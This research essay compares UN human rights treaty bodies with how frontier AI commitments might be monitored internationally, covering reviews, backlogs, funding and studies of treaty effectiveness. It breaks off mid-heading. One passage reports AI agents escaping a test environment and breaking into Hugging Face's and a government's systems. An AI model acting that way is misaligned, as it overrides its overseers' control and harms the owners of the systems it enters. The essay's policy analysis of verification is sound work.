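# Independent international monitoring of AI commitments: lessons from the UN human rights treaty bodies

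## How the treaty bodies work, and which AI commitments need a monitor

The United Nations human rights treaty bodies are ten committees of independent experts, each monitoring one human rights treaty. Their members read governments' reports on themselves, compare them with submissions from civil society and individual complainants, and publish criticism and recommendations. The oldest committee first met in 1970, so the system has more than half a century of practice in judging from outside whether a state, or a company inside it, is keeping a promise it has reasons to break. Governments have recently begun to discuss the same problem for artificial intelligence.

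The UN built the system one treaty at a time, so the committees differ in size, rules and calendar.

| Treaty body | Treaty (year of adoption) | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination | Convention on racial discrimination (1965) | 18 |
| Human Rights Committee | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | 18 |
| Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | 18 |
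| Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women | Convention on discrimination against women (1979) | 23 |
| Committee against Torture | Convention against Torture (1984) | 10 |
| Committee on the Rights of the Child | Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) | 18 |
| Committee on Migrant Workers | Convention on migrant workers (1990) | 14 |
| Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (2002) | 25 |
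| Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | Convention on disability rights (2006) | 18 |
| Committee on Enforced Disappearances | Convention on enforced disappearance (2006) | 10 |

Nine of the ten treaty bodies work mainly from documents. The tenth, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, visits prisons and police cells instead of reviewing government reports.

### Members, money and legal force

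States that have ratified a treaty, called state parties, may nominate candidates for its committee, and they elect the members by secret ballot, usually for four years. For the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the UN's Economic and Social Council elects the members instead. Members sit in a personal capacity and take no part in the review of their own country. Many are law professors or former judges, though some have spent their careers in government. An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the states under review choose their reviewers.

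Committee members do not make a living from the work. According to Bayefsky's *Report on the UN Human Rights Treaties* (1996), written for the International Law Association, members at the time received their expenses and a small honorarium, and each committee had the equivalent of one full-time professional on the UN staff. In 2002 the General Assembly cut the honoraria to one dollar a year. Staff of the UN human rights office in Geneva prepare the sessions. Most of the money comes from the regular UN budget, to which all member states contribute, but it has rarely covered the workload.

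A treaty binds the states that are party to it, but most states hold that the committee's conclusions about the treaty are not binding. No committee can fine a government, suspend it or order it to do anything. But the Human Rights Committee argued in a 2008 general comment that a state which accepts the complaints procedure must at least cooperate with it in good faith. Two years later, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice wrote that it gives "great weight" to the Committee's reading of the Covenant. This helps lawyers in court but does not oblige a government to change its laws.

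### One state through one cycle

The United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 and had its first review in New York in March 1995. Bayefsky found that the city's press did not mention the review.

The fourth round began at the end of 2011, when the US government sent the Human Rights Committee its periodic report. Each state party must submit one every few years to explain how it has carried out the treaty. In spring 2013 the Committee sent back a list of issues, which are written questions on points that its members find missing or unconvincing. US officials answered in writing that summer. Meanwhile, American civil liberties and human rights organisations sent in dozens of shadow reports that added to or contradicted the government's account.

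The next stage was the public dialogue, planned for October 2013 but held in Geneva in March 2014 because a budget dispute had shut down the US government. Over two days, US officials answered questions from Committee members. Later that month the Committee adopted its concluding observations, a list of concerns and recommendations. For the follow-up stage, it asked the government to reply within a year on four subjects: accountability for past abuses in counter-terrorism, gun violence, the detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and surveillance by the National Security Agency. The government replied in 2015. The Committee grades such replies from A, for a largely satisfactory answer, to E, for measures that run against the recommendation. Nothing further happens to a state with poor grades. The next dialogue with the United States took place in October 2023, nine and a half years after the previous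 one.

Several committees now offer a shorter route. They send their questions first, and the government's answers then count as the periodic report.

How much a dialogue reveals depends heavily on who attends and how candid they choose to be. In examples Bayefsky collected from the early 1990s, Algeria's representative told one committee that non-governmental organisations in the country "could operate in total freedom". Pakistan's delegation told the Committee on the Rights of the Child that it could not answer most of the specific points and that somebody better qualified would have to. But a Jamaican representative volunteered to the same committee that the country was unusually violent and that people commonly settled conflicts with guns. Bayefsky judged that governments typically made a series of incomplete or misleading statements, to which the experts responded with polite scepticism.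 Members usually noted the gaps and asked the government to fill them in its next report, which was years away. The formal follow-up stage was introduced later as a partial remedy.

Shadow reports matter so much because the committees can do hardly any research themselves. In the early years, many committee members from the Eastern bloc tried to keep out information from outside the UN, but by 1996 the committees generally welcomed it. Civil society groups also publicize the committees' conclusions in their own countries. When the women's rights committee published its conclusions on Japan in January 1995, Japanese women's groups had to obtain the text from abroad and translate it themselves.

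Alongside the reporting cycle, eight of the ten committees now take individual petitions. A person who claims to be the victim of a violation may complain to the committee if the state has accepted the procedure. They must normally have exhausted domestic remedies first. The committee then issues a decision on the merits, known as its Views.

### Monitoring and verification

All of this is monitoring, in which experts collect and assess information about whether a state keeps its commitments. Verification, which is narrower, means checking a party's claims against evidence the party does not control.

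The American review shows the gap between the two. When officials wrote their report in 2011, the National Security Agency's bulk collection of domestic telephone records was secret. The Human Rights Committee could criticise the programme in 2014 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, had given documents about it to journalists in June 2013. The Committee's members had no right to enter an agency building or demand a file. Without the leak, the government would probably have answered even the most careful questions by describing the relevant statutes and assuring the Committee that officials obey them.

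The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A shadow report is evidence that the government does not control, so a committee that has a good one is doing some verification. But it can verify only what someone else has documented, sometimes at personal risk. An arms inspector checks the state's own declaration, for instance of what a facility contains, by going there and counting. If the count differs from the declaration, the inspector has a finding that does not depend on the state's candour or a local activist's courage.

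Neither method helps much when the commitment is loosely worded. The human rights treaties let governments restrict many rights for the sake of public order, morality or national security. In July 1993, Iran's representative told the Human Rights Committee that Iran "conformed strictly to the Covenant" because its restrictions on expression fell under those exceptions. Bayefsky notes that members now challenge such claims. But more facts about Iranian censorship would not have settled the dispute, because it was about what Iran had promised.

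### What there is to monitor in AI

A run of incidents in the summer of 2026 made the question urgent for many governments. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models had reached real outside systems during similar tests. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) records that in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

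The current promises by companies and governments concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Breaches of some promises would be much easier to see than breaches of others.

A promise to publish a safety protocol hardly needs a monitor, since anyone can look for the document. A promise to test models before release is harder to check. Outsiders may see a summary of the tests, but unless someone independent has had access, they cannot know whether the company ran them on the model it finally released or left out the bad results. A company breaks a promise to report incidents by staying silent, and whether anyone notices depends on where the damage occurred. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July break-in from its own records because the agents had entered its systems. If they had misbehaved only on OpenAI's servers, all the evidence would have stayed with OpenAI.

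Promises of restraint are the hardest to monitor, such as promises to stay below some level of capability, halt a training run, or limit the compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres) that goes into a model. A company or government could break such a promise inside its own buildings, perhaps without any victim who would know to complain, so reports and complaints would reveal little. An international agreement would need verification as well as monitoring for these promises, and for testing on models that nobody outside the company or government has seen.

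Few such limits exist yet in a form that anyone could check. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the text as recommending internal controls, leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. This is weaker than the treaty-body system, where a government must at least report to people outside it.

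Human rights treaties bind states, and the treaty bodies mostly review the conduct of the state's own police, courts and ministries. States would also sign an agreement on frontier AI, but companies would do most of what it regulates. A government might therefore report to the monitor in good faith and still be wrong because a company had misled it.

### Who wants an international monitor

The clearest request so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September 2026, the week heads of government met in New York for the UN General Assembly. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. When the Dutch government released the text the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21. The signatories want companies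 to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The text uses the word "explore", which is weaker than "create". It also leaves open whether an institution that enables verification would employ its own inspectors or only arrange for national bodies to check one another.

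The states that did not sign are a better guide to the call's prospects. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. Since American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, the call came largely from states that would benefit from inspections and had relatively little of their own to inspect. By contrast, more than three-quarters of the world's states had ratified five of the six main human rights treaties by 1996, including many governments with dreadful records. The weakness of the treaties' committees probably made joining easier.

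The US position was no surprise by then. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his speech as a rejection of any global framework. On 22 September Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly and promised to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

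The next day, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a co-founder of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the ambassadors. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a licensing system for frontier AI and said that "the dangers are real and imminent". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that decisions this important would need cooperation between states (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

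None of this persuaded the American delegation. The Center on International Cooperation quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It is less clear how much oversight China would accept. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN framework, a position a government can hold without ever letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

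China has meanwhile sponsored its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), a state newspaper report, lists the organisation's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", but mentions no power to check what members do.

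After a summit in Washington, China and the United States announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Through such a channel, each government tells the other only what it chooses to, and no third party takes part. China's one-page statement gave few details. The channel may still be worth having, much as hotlines between nuclear powers were, and the agreement suggests that Washington objects to institutions more than to exchanging information.

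The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all UN members take part, is a newer and milder forum. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the first meeting of the whole UN membership devoted to the subject. The European Union's statement to that meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), praises the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a source of shared facts and asks for timely exchange of information, but proposes no monitor. The panel gives governments useful common evidence about the technology, but it has no mandate to say whether a particular state has kept its promises.

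Since September the language has become somewhat stronger. On 9 November President Macron of France hosted a meeting at which six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a new declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify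 risks" and for a multilateral framework with independent oversight that would also cover the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The idea has prominent supporters, but there is not yet a treaty it could be part of. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of the leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

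### Why the treaty bodies are a useful test

If governments create an AI monitoring body in the next few years, the easiest version to agree on will probably resemble a treaty body. States would write reports, experts would comment on them, outsiders would submit material, and no state would have to admit inspectors or accept penalties. Diplomats know the model, it costs little, and it leaves sovereignty largely intact. It also has the longest record. The treaty bodies have completed several thousand reviews of states under every kind of government, so researchers can study whether reports and complaints change what states do when the committees have little power to enforce them.

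Human rights committees have one large advantage over any AI monitor, because violations usually leave victims and witnesses, and many countries have organisations that collect their testimony. An unauthorised training run may leave no victims or witnesses. But an AI monitor may have far fewer places to inspect, because frontier AI depends on large data centres and on specialised chips that only a few companies can make, while torture and discrimination happen in thousands of police stations and workplaces. If so, disappointing results from the treaty bodies would be strong evidence against an AI monitor that relied on reports and complaints, but much weaker evidence against one whose staff could inspect sites.

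## Institutional records: late reports, backlogs and lost meeting time

Monitoring that relies on governments' reports about themselves works only if governments submit the reports and someone reads them while they are still current. The UN keeps figures on both, so this is the easiest part of the treaty bodies' record to check. Most of the figures come from the Secretary-General's reports on the committees, which go to the General Assembly every two years.

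His fifth report, *Status of the human rights treaty body system* (United Nations, 2024), shows that 54 of the 197 state parties, or 27%, had no overdue report under any treaty at the end of 2023. The other 143 together owed 483 reports. Of these, 208 were initial reports, the first account a government must give of what it is doing to carry out a treaty it has joined. The committees' chairs have complained of reports more than 25 years late, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organisation that follows their work.

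Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020), a summary of the Secretary-General's third report, gives an older set of figures, and ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026) gives a newer count of the queue.

| Date | States with nothing overdue | Reports overdue | Reports waiting for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | under 20% | 569 | 183 |
| End of 2021 | 15% | 591 | 441 |
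| End of 2023 | 27% | 483 | 373 |
| January 2026 | no figure | no figure | 332 |

The pandemic, when the committees could hold few reviews, accounts for much of the jump to 441. The backlog has shrunk since then mainly because states submitted fewer reports, about 116 a year in 2020–2023, down from 135 a year in 2018–2021. The committees reviewed 136 a year in 2022 and 2023, almost exactly as many as before the pandemic.

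The fall in overdue reports is partly real. The UN trained officials from more than 100 countries in 2022 and 2023, and states submitted 223 overdue reports in those two years. But a state with a report in the queue usually has no other report due until the committee has dealt with that one, so a slow committee will tend to have fewer late states. The counts of waiting reports are also not fully consistent. ISHR (2024) quotes the chairs' figure of 493 in May 2024, which is very unlikely to be the same count as the 373 from five months earlier.

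All these figures measure how many reports states submitted and how many the committees reviewed. They do not show whether police tortured fewer people afterwards. A government that reports on time may ignore every recommendation, and one that reports ten years late may have reformed its prisons for unrelated reasons. Institutional records are therefore better evidence of failure than of success, because completed reviews might have changed nothing, while a review that never took place cannot have helped much, except perhaps where a government made changes in anticipation of it.

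The Secretary-General also reports to the Human Rights Council every year. The latest annual report, *Measures taken to implement resolution 9/8* (United Nations, 2025), consists mostly of links and has no statistics of its own. It schedules the sixth two-yearly report for the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. For 2025 and 2026, the most useful figures come from UN staff, the committees' chairs and ISHR.

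### The lost sessions of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Preeti Saran, who chairs the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, told governments that over 30% of meeting time had been lost in 2025 (UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026)). In June, UN staff told the chairs of all ten committees that 40% of meeting time was cancelled for 2025 and 43% for 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the briefing, *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). The estimates probably use different baselines, because the committees have for years received less meeting time than they are entitled to.

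The number of reviews is less ambiguous. It fell from 145 in 2024 to 103 in 2025, and UN staff expected about 86 for 2026, a drop of roughly 40% in two years. (ISHR labels the first two figures "sessions", but the committees hold only a few dozen sessions a year, so they must be reviews.)

The Committee against Torture lost a session to a cash shortage for the first time in its history, along with the six country reviews planned for it. The Human Rights Committee lost a whole session in 2025 and another in 2026. The disability committee's sessions shrank from 20 working days to 12, although more than 30 states had not yet come before it. According to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), the treaty body chairs told the General Assembly in autumn 2026 that the year's cancellations had postponed 51 state reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual petitions.

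The chairs also warned that clearing the backlog would now take almost four years. Dividing the 332 waiting reports by 86 reviews a year gives 3.9 years, assuming that no state submits a new report. The chairs compared this with two years in 2023, but the Secretary-General's figure for 2023 was 2.74 years, so the wait has grown by about 40% rather than doubled. The backlog is smaller than it was in 2023, but the wait is longer because the committees are reviewing far fewer reports.

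### How long a state waits between reviews

If a committee reviewed every state in turn, the average interval between two reviews of the same state would be

interval in years = number of state parties ÷ reviews per year.

The Convention on the Rights of the Child has about 196 parties, each due to report every five years. Its committee carried out 24 reviews in 2024, and at that rate reviewing every party would take just over 8 years. The committee then lost one of its three yearly sessions and the number of reviews fell to 15, raising that to about 13 years. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are both less than 13 years old, so a monitor of frontier AI on the same timetable could miss a company's whole history between reviews.

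Across the whole system, states have ratified the nine treaties that involve reporting 1,404 times. At the 2022–2023 rate of 136 reviews a year, reviewing one report for each ratification would take a little over 10 years. It would take almost 14 years at the 2025 rate, which is also the upper figure the chairs gave the Assembly, and more than 16 at the 2026 rate. In June, UN staff did the same calculation for each committee separately and got figures of up to 22 years, with an average of about 18. Under most of the treaties, states are supposed to report every four or five years, and under one, every two.

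In practice the committees mostly review the states that report, rather than every state in turn, so a conscientious government may be examined every six or seven years while one that does not report is never examined. Reports also go out of date while they wait for review. When a committee reaches one that has waited four years, the government has to supply new information, civil society groups have to update their shadow reports, and the staff have to read everything again.

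### A queue that depends on missing reports

The committees can keep their backlog to a few years only because so many states do not report. Each committee is supposed to review two and a half reports per week of meetings. At that pace, the 483 reports overdue at the end of 2023 would have taken about 193 weeks to review, and the committees together had around 57 weeks a year for reviews. If all the overdue reports had arrived at once, the backlog would have grown from 373 reports to 856, more than six years of work.

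Geneva Academy published the same calculation for 2020. The reports in the queue amounted to about 70 weeks of work, and the missing ones would have added another 219 weeks. So the system has never had the capacity to review every report if all states submitted them on time. Nahla Haidar, who chairs the women's rights committee, complained at the June meeting that her colleagues were being told that more work on their side would bring in more reports, for which there would be no staff. She called it a vicious circle.

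Governments also know about the backlog, and one of the UN officials at the meeting accepted that a state has little reason to write a report that nobody will discuss for four or five years.

When governments stop reporting, a committee also loses meeting time, however many states have ratified its treaty. Since 2015 a formula has set each committee's time according to the number of reports it received over the previous four years. The total for all committees was 101.6 weeks for 2021, 95.9 weeks from 2024 and 90.75 weeks for 2026 and 2027. A government that wanted to weaken a committee could stop sending reports instead of voting against its budget, although most late governments are probably short of staff or interest and have no such plan.

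Some governments blame the committees for the backlog. At the February meeting with Saran's committee, one delegate attributed it to the time members spend on petitions and on general comments, the documents in which they interpret the treaty. The complaint has some merit. Activities other than state reviews and petitions take up about 18 of the 90.75 weeks, and if the committees spent all of that time on reviews instead, they could review another 45 states a year. But they also use those weeks to follow up earlier recommendations and issue urgent warnings, and most of the reviews lost in 2025 and 2026 were lost because whole sessions did not take place.

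### Unpaid dues and the rule change of June 2026

The treaty bodies depend almost entirely on the UN's regular budget, and each member state's share of that budget is due within 30 days of the invoice. In spring 2026 Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, told the Assembly's budget committee that collections in 2025 were the lowest in seven years and that the year ended with record arrears of $1.57 billion (UN Press, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, 2026).

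Most countries pay their UN dues. By the end of April 2026, 106 had paid in full, the highest number for that time of year in two decades. But states still owed $2.8 billion, including old debts. The United States owed $2.04 billion of this, China $429 million and Japan $152 million. The chair of the June meeting said that two countries are responsible for 42% of the regular budget. This leaves the committees badly exposed to the decisions of two governments.

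Late payments to the UN cause damage, as do refusals to pay. When the UN does not know whether it can pay salaries in December, it holds back spending in the spring, and money that arrives in November is too late for a session cancelled in July.

Until this summer, an accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the Assembly approves a budget of $100, states pay $80, and the UN therefore spends only $80. The rule treated the missing $20 as a saving and took it off the next year's bills. Even if every state then paid in full, the UN would collect only $80 towards another $100 budget. In effect, the UN had to refund money it had never received, and some of the refund went to the states that had not paid.

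On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a trial period of four years. Under the new procedure, described in *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* (Camelli, 2026), the UN still calculates the unspent amount and divides it among the members. It returns the part backed by cash it has collected, or sets that part against a member's debts. It holds the part that results from unpaid dues in a separate account until those dues arrive.

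The change cut the amount the UN expected to return within a year, across all its budgets, from $1.5 billion to about $320 million, according to UN Press' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026). Without the change, the refund due in January 2027 for the regular budget alone would have been $420 million, about 13% of the year's total. But Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, said the decision "does not do away with all the problems" (Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)). He thinks the remedy is for all members to pay their dues in full, and he expected the United States to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more.

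The new rule's effect on late payers is less clear. In *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis*, ISHR welcomed the end of refunds to states that pay too late in the year for the UN to spend the money. But as Camelli describes the rule, late payments still count as cash collected, and the UN would have to return whatever it had not spent. If Camelli is right, the reform deals with non-payment much better than with late payment.

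The return of cash will not restore lost posts either. The 2026 budget abolished 117 posts at the UN human rights office, nearly all of them vacant because the cash shortage had caused a hiring freeze. In October 2026 Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget by a further 1.2% for 2027, and the UN warned in its summary that efficiency gains would not be enough to end the cash crisis (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)).

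### Twenty years of repairs

The committees were behind with their work well before the cash crisis made the delays much worse, and people have been trying to repair the system for two decades.

The most ambitious attempt at reform came in 2006, when Louise Arbour, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, proposed replacing the seven existing committees with a single standing body of full-time, paid experts. Each state would have reported to that body on all the treaties it had joined. The plan required either amending all the treaties or finding a legal way to avoid doing so, and few governments wanted to start on that. Several committees objected, and groups working on women's and children's rights feared that a general body would neglect their subjects. That December, the General Assembly adopted two more treaties, on disability and on enforced disappearance, each with its own committee.

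The next major reform, Resolution 68/268 of April 2014, left the committees as they were and tried to give them enough meeting time by introducing the formula based on reports received. It worked at first. Meeting time rose from about 70 weeks a year to about 92, and in 2015–2017 the Assembly also paid for the staff needed to support it. From 2018 the Assembly largely stopped paying for this support, although one week of state reviews takes about 15 weeks of a professional's time in Geneva. In 2023 the human rights office could support only 88 weeks of meetings. The Assembly approved new posts for 2024, but the hiring freeze was already in force, and the office had not filled any of them by the time of the Secretary-General's report that September.

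Several committees offer simplified reporting, in which the committee sends its questions before the government reports. This was supposed to save governments work and encourage them to submit more reports. The Committee against Torture invented the procedure and is still happy with it. One of its members told the June meeting that it had made the dialogues more focused and practical. In most other committees, the results have been disappointing. The number of reports received, including simplified ones, has fallen steeply since 2019.

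The main reason is that the procedure moves work from the government to the committee. Somebody in Geneva has to research the country and write tailored questions before there is a report to start from. Saran's committee spent several sessions preparing for the change, then learned there was no money to carry it out. In June she asked the UN staff why they had let the committee waste that time. The Human Rights Committee sends out its questions, but governments miss the one-year deadline for answering them. As an incentive, the racial discrimination committee now offers the procedure only to states with a long-overdue report, and states that have reported on time feel penalised.

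The questions have also got worse, because the cuts ended most of the preparatory meetings at which activists could speak to committee members in confidence. Haidar said that people who fear reprisals hold back in writing, so her committee's questions and the answers it gets are now duller. Her colleague from the racial discrimination committee wanted to drop the procedure altogether, arguing that "you scrap policies that do not work". That seems too strong, given the torture committee's experience, but the procedure clearly needs more staff than most committees have.

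A committee can also use other information to review a state that has sent no report. In theory, this removes the advantage of not reporting. Such a review happened once in 2024 and 2025. UN staff gave the number without explaining it, but the likely reason is the backlog, because reviewing a state that hasn't reported leaves less time for states that have reported and already waited years. These reviews also need more research than ordinary ones, and there are now fewer people to do it.

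The current proposal is a fixed calendar, which the chairs agreed on in 2022. Each committee would review each state every eight years, whether or not the state had reported, with a shorter written follow-up halfway through. Governments would know their dates years ahead, and the committees would no longer lose meeting time when states failed to report. This is probably the best designed of the five repairs, because it removes the reward for not reporting that the 2014 formula created. It would also need the most meeting time. The Secretary-General's 2024 report puts the need at 122.7 weeks a year, 35% more than the 90.75 weeks that the formula allows for 2026 and 2027. After the cancellations, the committees are probably meeting for only a little over 50 weeks a year.

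The calendar also depends on reviewing states that have not submitted a report, which the committees rarely do. Its eight-year cycle is longer than the reporting interval set in most of the treaties, so even with full funding it would formalize a delay that the drafters did not intend.

The General Assembly has not taken the decision. A UN General Assembly (2024) draft resolution mentioned "a clear and regularized cycle" in its preamble and took note of the Secretary-General's report. On 30 September 2026, 185 civil society organisations told the Human Rights Council that the system was in a "downward spiral" and asked for reliable funding and for reviews scheduled well in advance (ISHR's *HRC63* (2026)). Seven weeks later, the Assembly had a new draft resolution before it. According to ISHR, the draft repeated the 2024 commitments and added no new measures.

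## Cross-country statistics: whether ratifying and reporting change conduct

Late reports and cancelled sessions matter only if reviews do some good. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested this with large data sets that list, for each country and year, the government's treaty record and a score for how it treats people. Early studies mostly found that governments do not behave better after ratifying a treaty. More recent studies have found modest improvements after repeated reviews by a committee. All of these studies are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to ratify and when to report, and because nobody can count torture directly.

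### Early studies of ratification

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002), a study by a legal scholar, started most of the debate. It covers 6,474 country-years from 166 states between 1960 and 1999 and measures conduct in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political equality. Hathaway scored torture from 1 to 5 based on the US State Department's annual report on each country. For women's equality she used the percentage of men in parliament, which is objective but only loosely related to what the treaty requires.

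In the raw comparison, countries that had ratified generally had better scores. Hathaway then used regressions to control for wealth, war, population, democracy, foreign aid and the previous year's score, and tested whether the number of years since ratification still predicted a country's score. For most of the worldwide treaties it did not. The exceptions were the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture, whose parties had worse scores than expected from their other characteristics.

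Neither of those two results was robust. The genocide result was statistically significant only when Hathaway controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, and the torture result was significant only when she left those controls out. Full democracies were an exception to the general pattern, because their ratification was associated with somewhat better conduct, but the gains could be tiny. Among full democracies that had joined the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, each additional year since ratification was associated with a share of men in parliament about 0.04 percentage points lower.

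Hathaway's explanation was that ratifying is an easy way to express a commitment. A government gets credit for its position and faces less pressure, and because hardly anyone checks, it can carry on as before. She also gave two less damning explanations: countries with worse practices may be keener to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about violations in countries that have ratified.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a bleaker result. They compared how many of six core treaties each of 153 states had ratified with its level of repression from 1976 to 1999. They measured repression on a five-point scale covering political murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, again drawn mainly from State Department reports. States that had ratified more treaties tended to repress more. For an average autocracy with average links to international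 civil society, the predicted probability of "widespread" repression, the middle category of the scale, rose from 28% with no treaties ratified to 42% with all six. For a comparable democracy, it rose from 18% to 30%. States with more links to international civil society, measured by their citizens' memberships in international non-governmental organisations, tended to repress less.

These differences are large, but they depend on how the model accounts for changes over time. The coefficient on the number of treaties was −0.069 in the main model, where a negative number means more repression. It shrank to −0.043 when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui added a marker for the years after the cold war. When they gave every year its own effect (and dropped the previous year's score), it was −0.034 and no longer distinguishable from zero. A good part of the apparent harm therefore came from something that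 changed over time for all countries at once.

### Why ratifiers and non-ratifiers are hard to compare

A drug trial assigns patients to treatment at random. Governments assign themselves to treaties, so a comparison between those that ratified and those that did not mixes two things:

difference in scores = effect of the treaty on the ratifiers + difference that would have existed anyway.

The second term can be positive or negative. It makes a useless treaty look effective if governments ratify when they already comply, and a useful treaty look harmful if abusive governments ratify to improve their image. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, model an authoritarian government that signs the convention and then violates it to show the domestic opposition that it will use repression whatever the consequences abroad. In that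 case, signing would be correlated with torture even though the treaty had caused none of it.

Controlling for wealth or democracy adjusts only for differences that researchers have measured. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, objected that states do not "randomly sort into ratifiers and nonratifiers", and that the early studies assumed a treaty would have the same effect everywhere. *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties* (Hicks 2021), a review of the research for the British government, sets out both criticisms. It also notes that later writers often cite the early studies as proof that treaties do nothing, though the early researchers were careful not to claim this.

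Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), used instrumental variables to address the possibility that a government's good intentions explain both its ratification and its better conduct. These variables are factors that affect whether a government ratifies but should have no other effect on its conduct, such as how its police treat prisoners. She used the country's legal tradition, the difficulty of its ratification procedure and the number of neighbours that had already ratified. If the part of ratification that these factors explain still predicts better conduct, good intentions are a less likely explanation. The number of neighbours is the weak point, because a wave of democratisation could lead a whole region to ratify treaties and reform its police at the same time.

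With this method Simmons found that ratification improved practices on average, but that for rights such as freedom from torture the gains were concentrated in partly democratic and transitional states. She attributes this pattern to domestic pressure. People who invoke the treaty in a stable autocracy risk repression, and people in a stable democracy seldom need it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), however, in *Justice Lost!*, read the accumulating evidence as showing that treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong. Hathaway's exception was for full democracies. All of them agree that ratification does little in the most repressive states.

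If that pattern carries over to AI, it is discouraging, because China is a stable autocracy. The United States is harder to place. Simmons expects little change in established democracies because citizens there already enjoy the rights in question, but they do not already have protection from dangerous AI systems.

The strength of the commitment may matter too. In 2012 the sociologist Wade Cole compared states that had only ratified a treaty with states that had also accepted its optional complaints procedures, using data for 1981–2007 and a two-stage correction for selection. States with the stronger commitments often had better practices. Hathaway had found no significant effect for the optional protocol that allows individual petitions under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the correction for selection probably makes a difference. But accepting complaints is the most self-selected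 step, since a government that expects to lose many cases has good reason to stay out.

### How stricter monitors can hide an improvement

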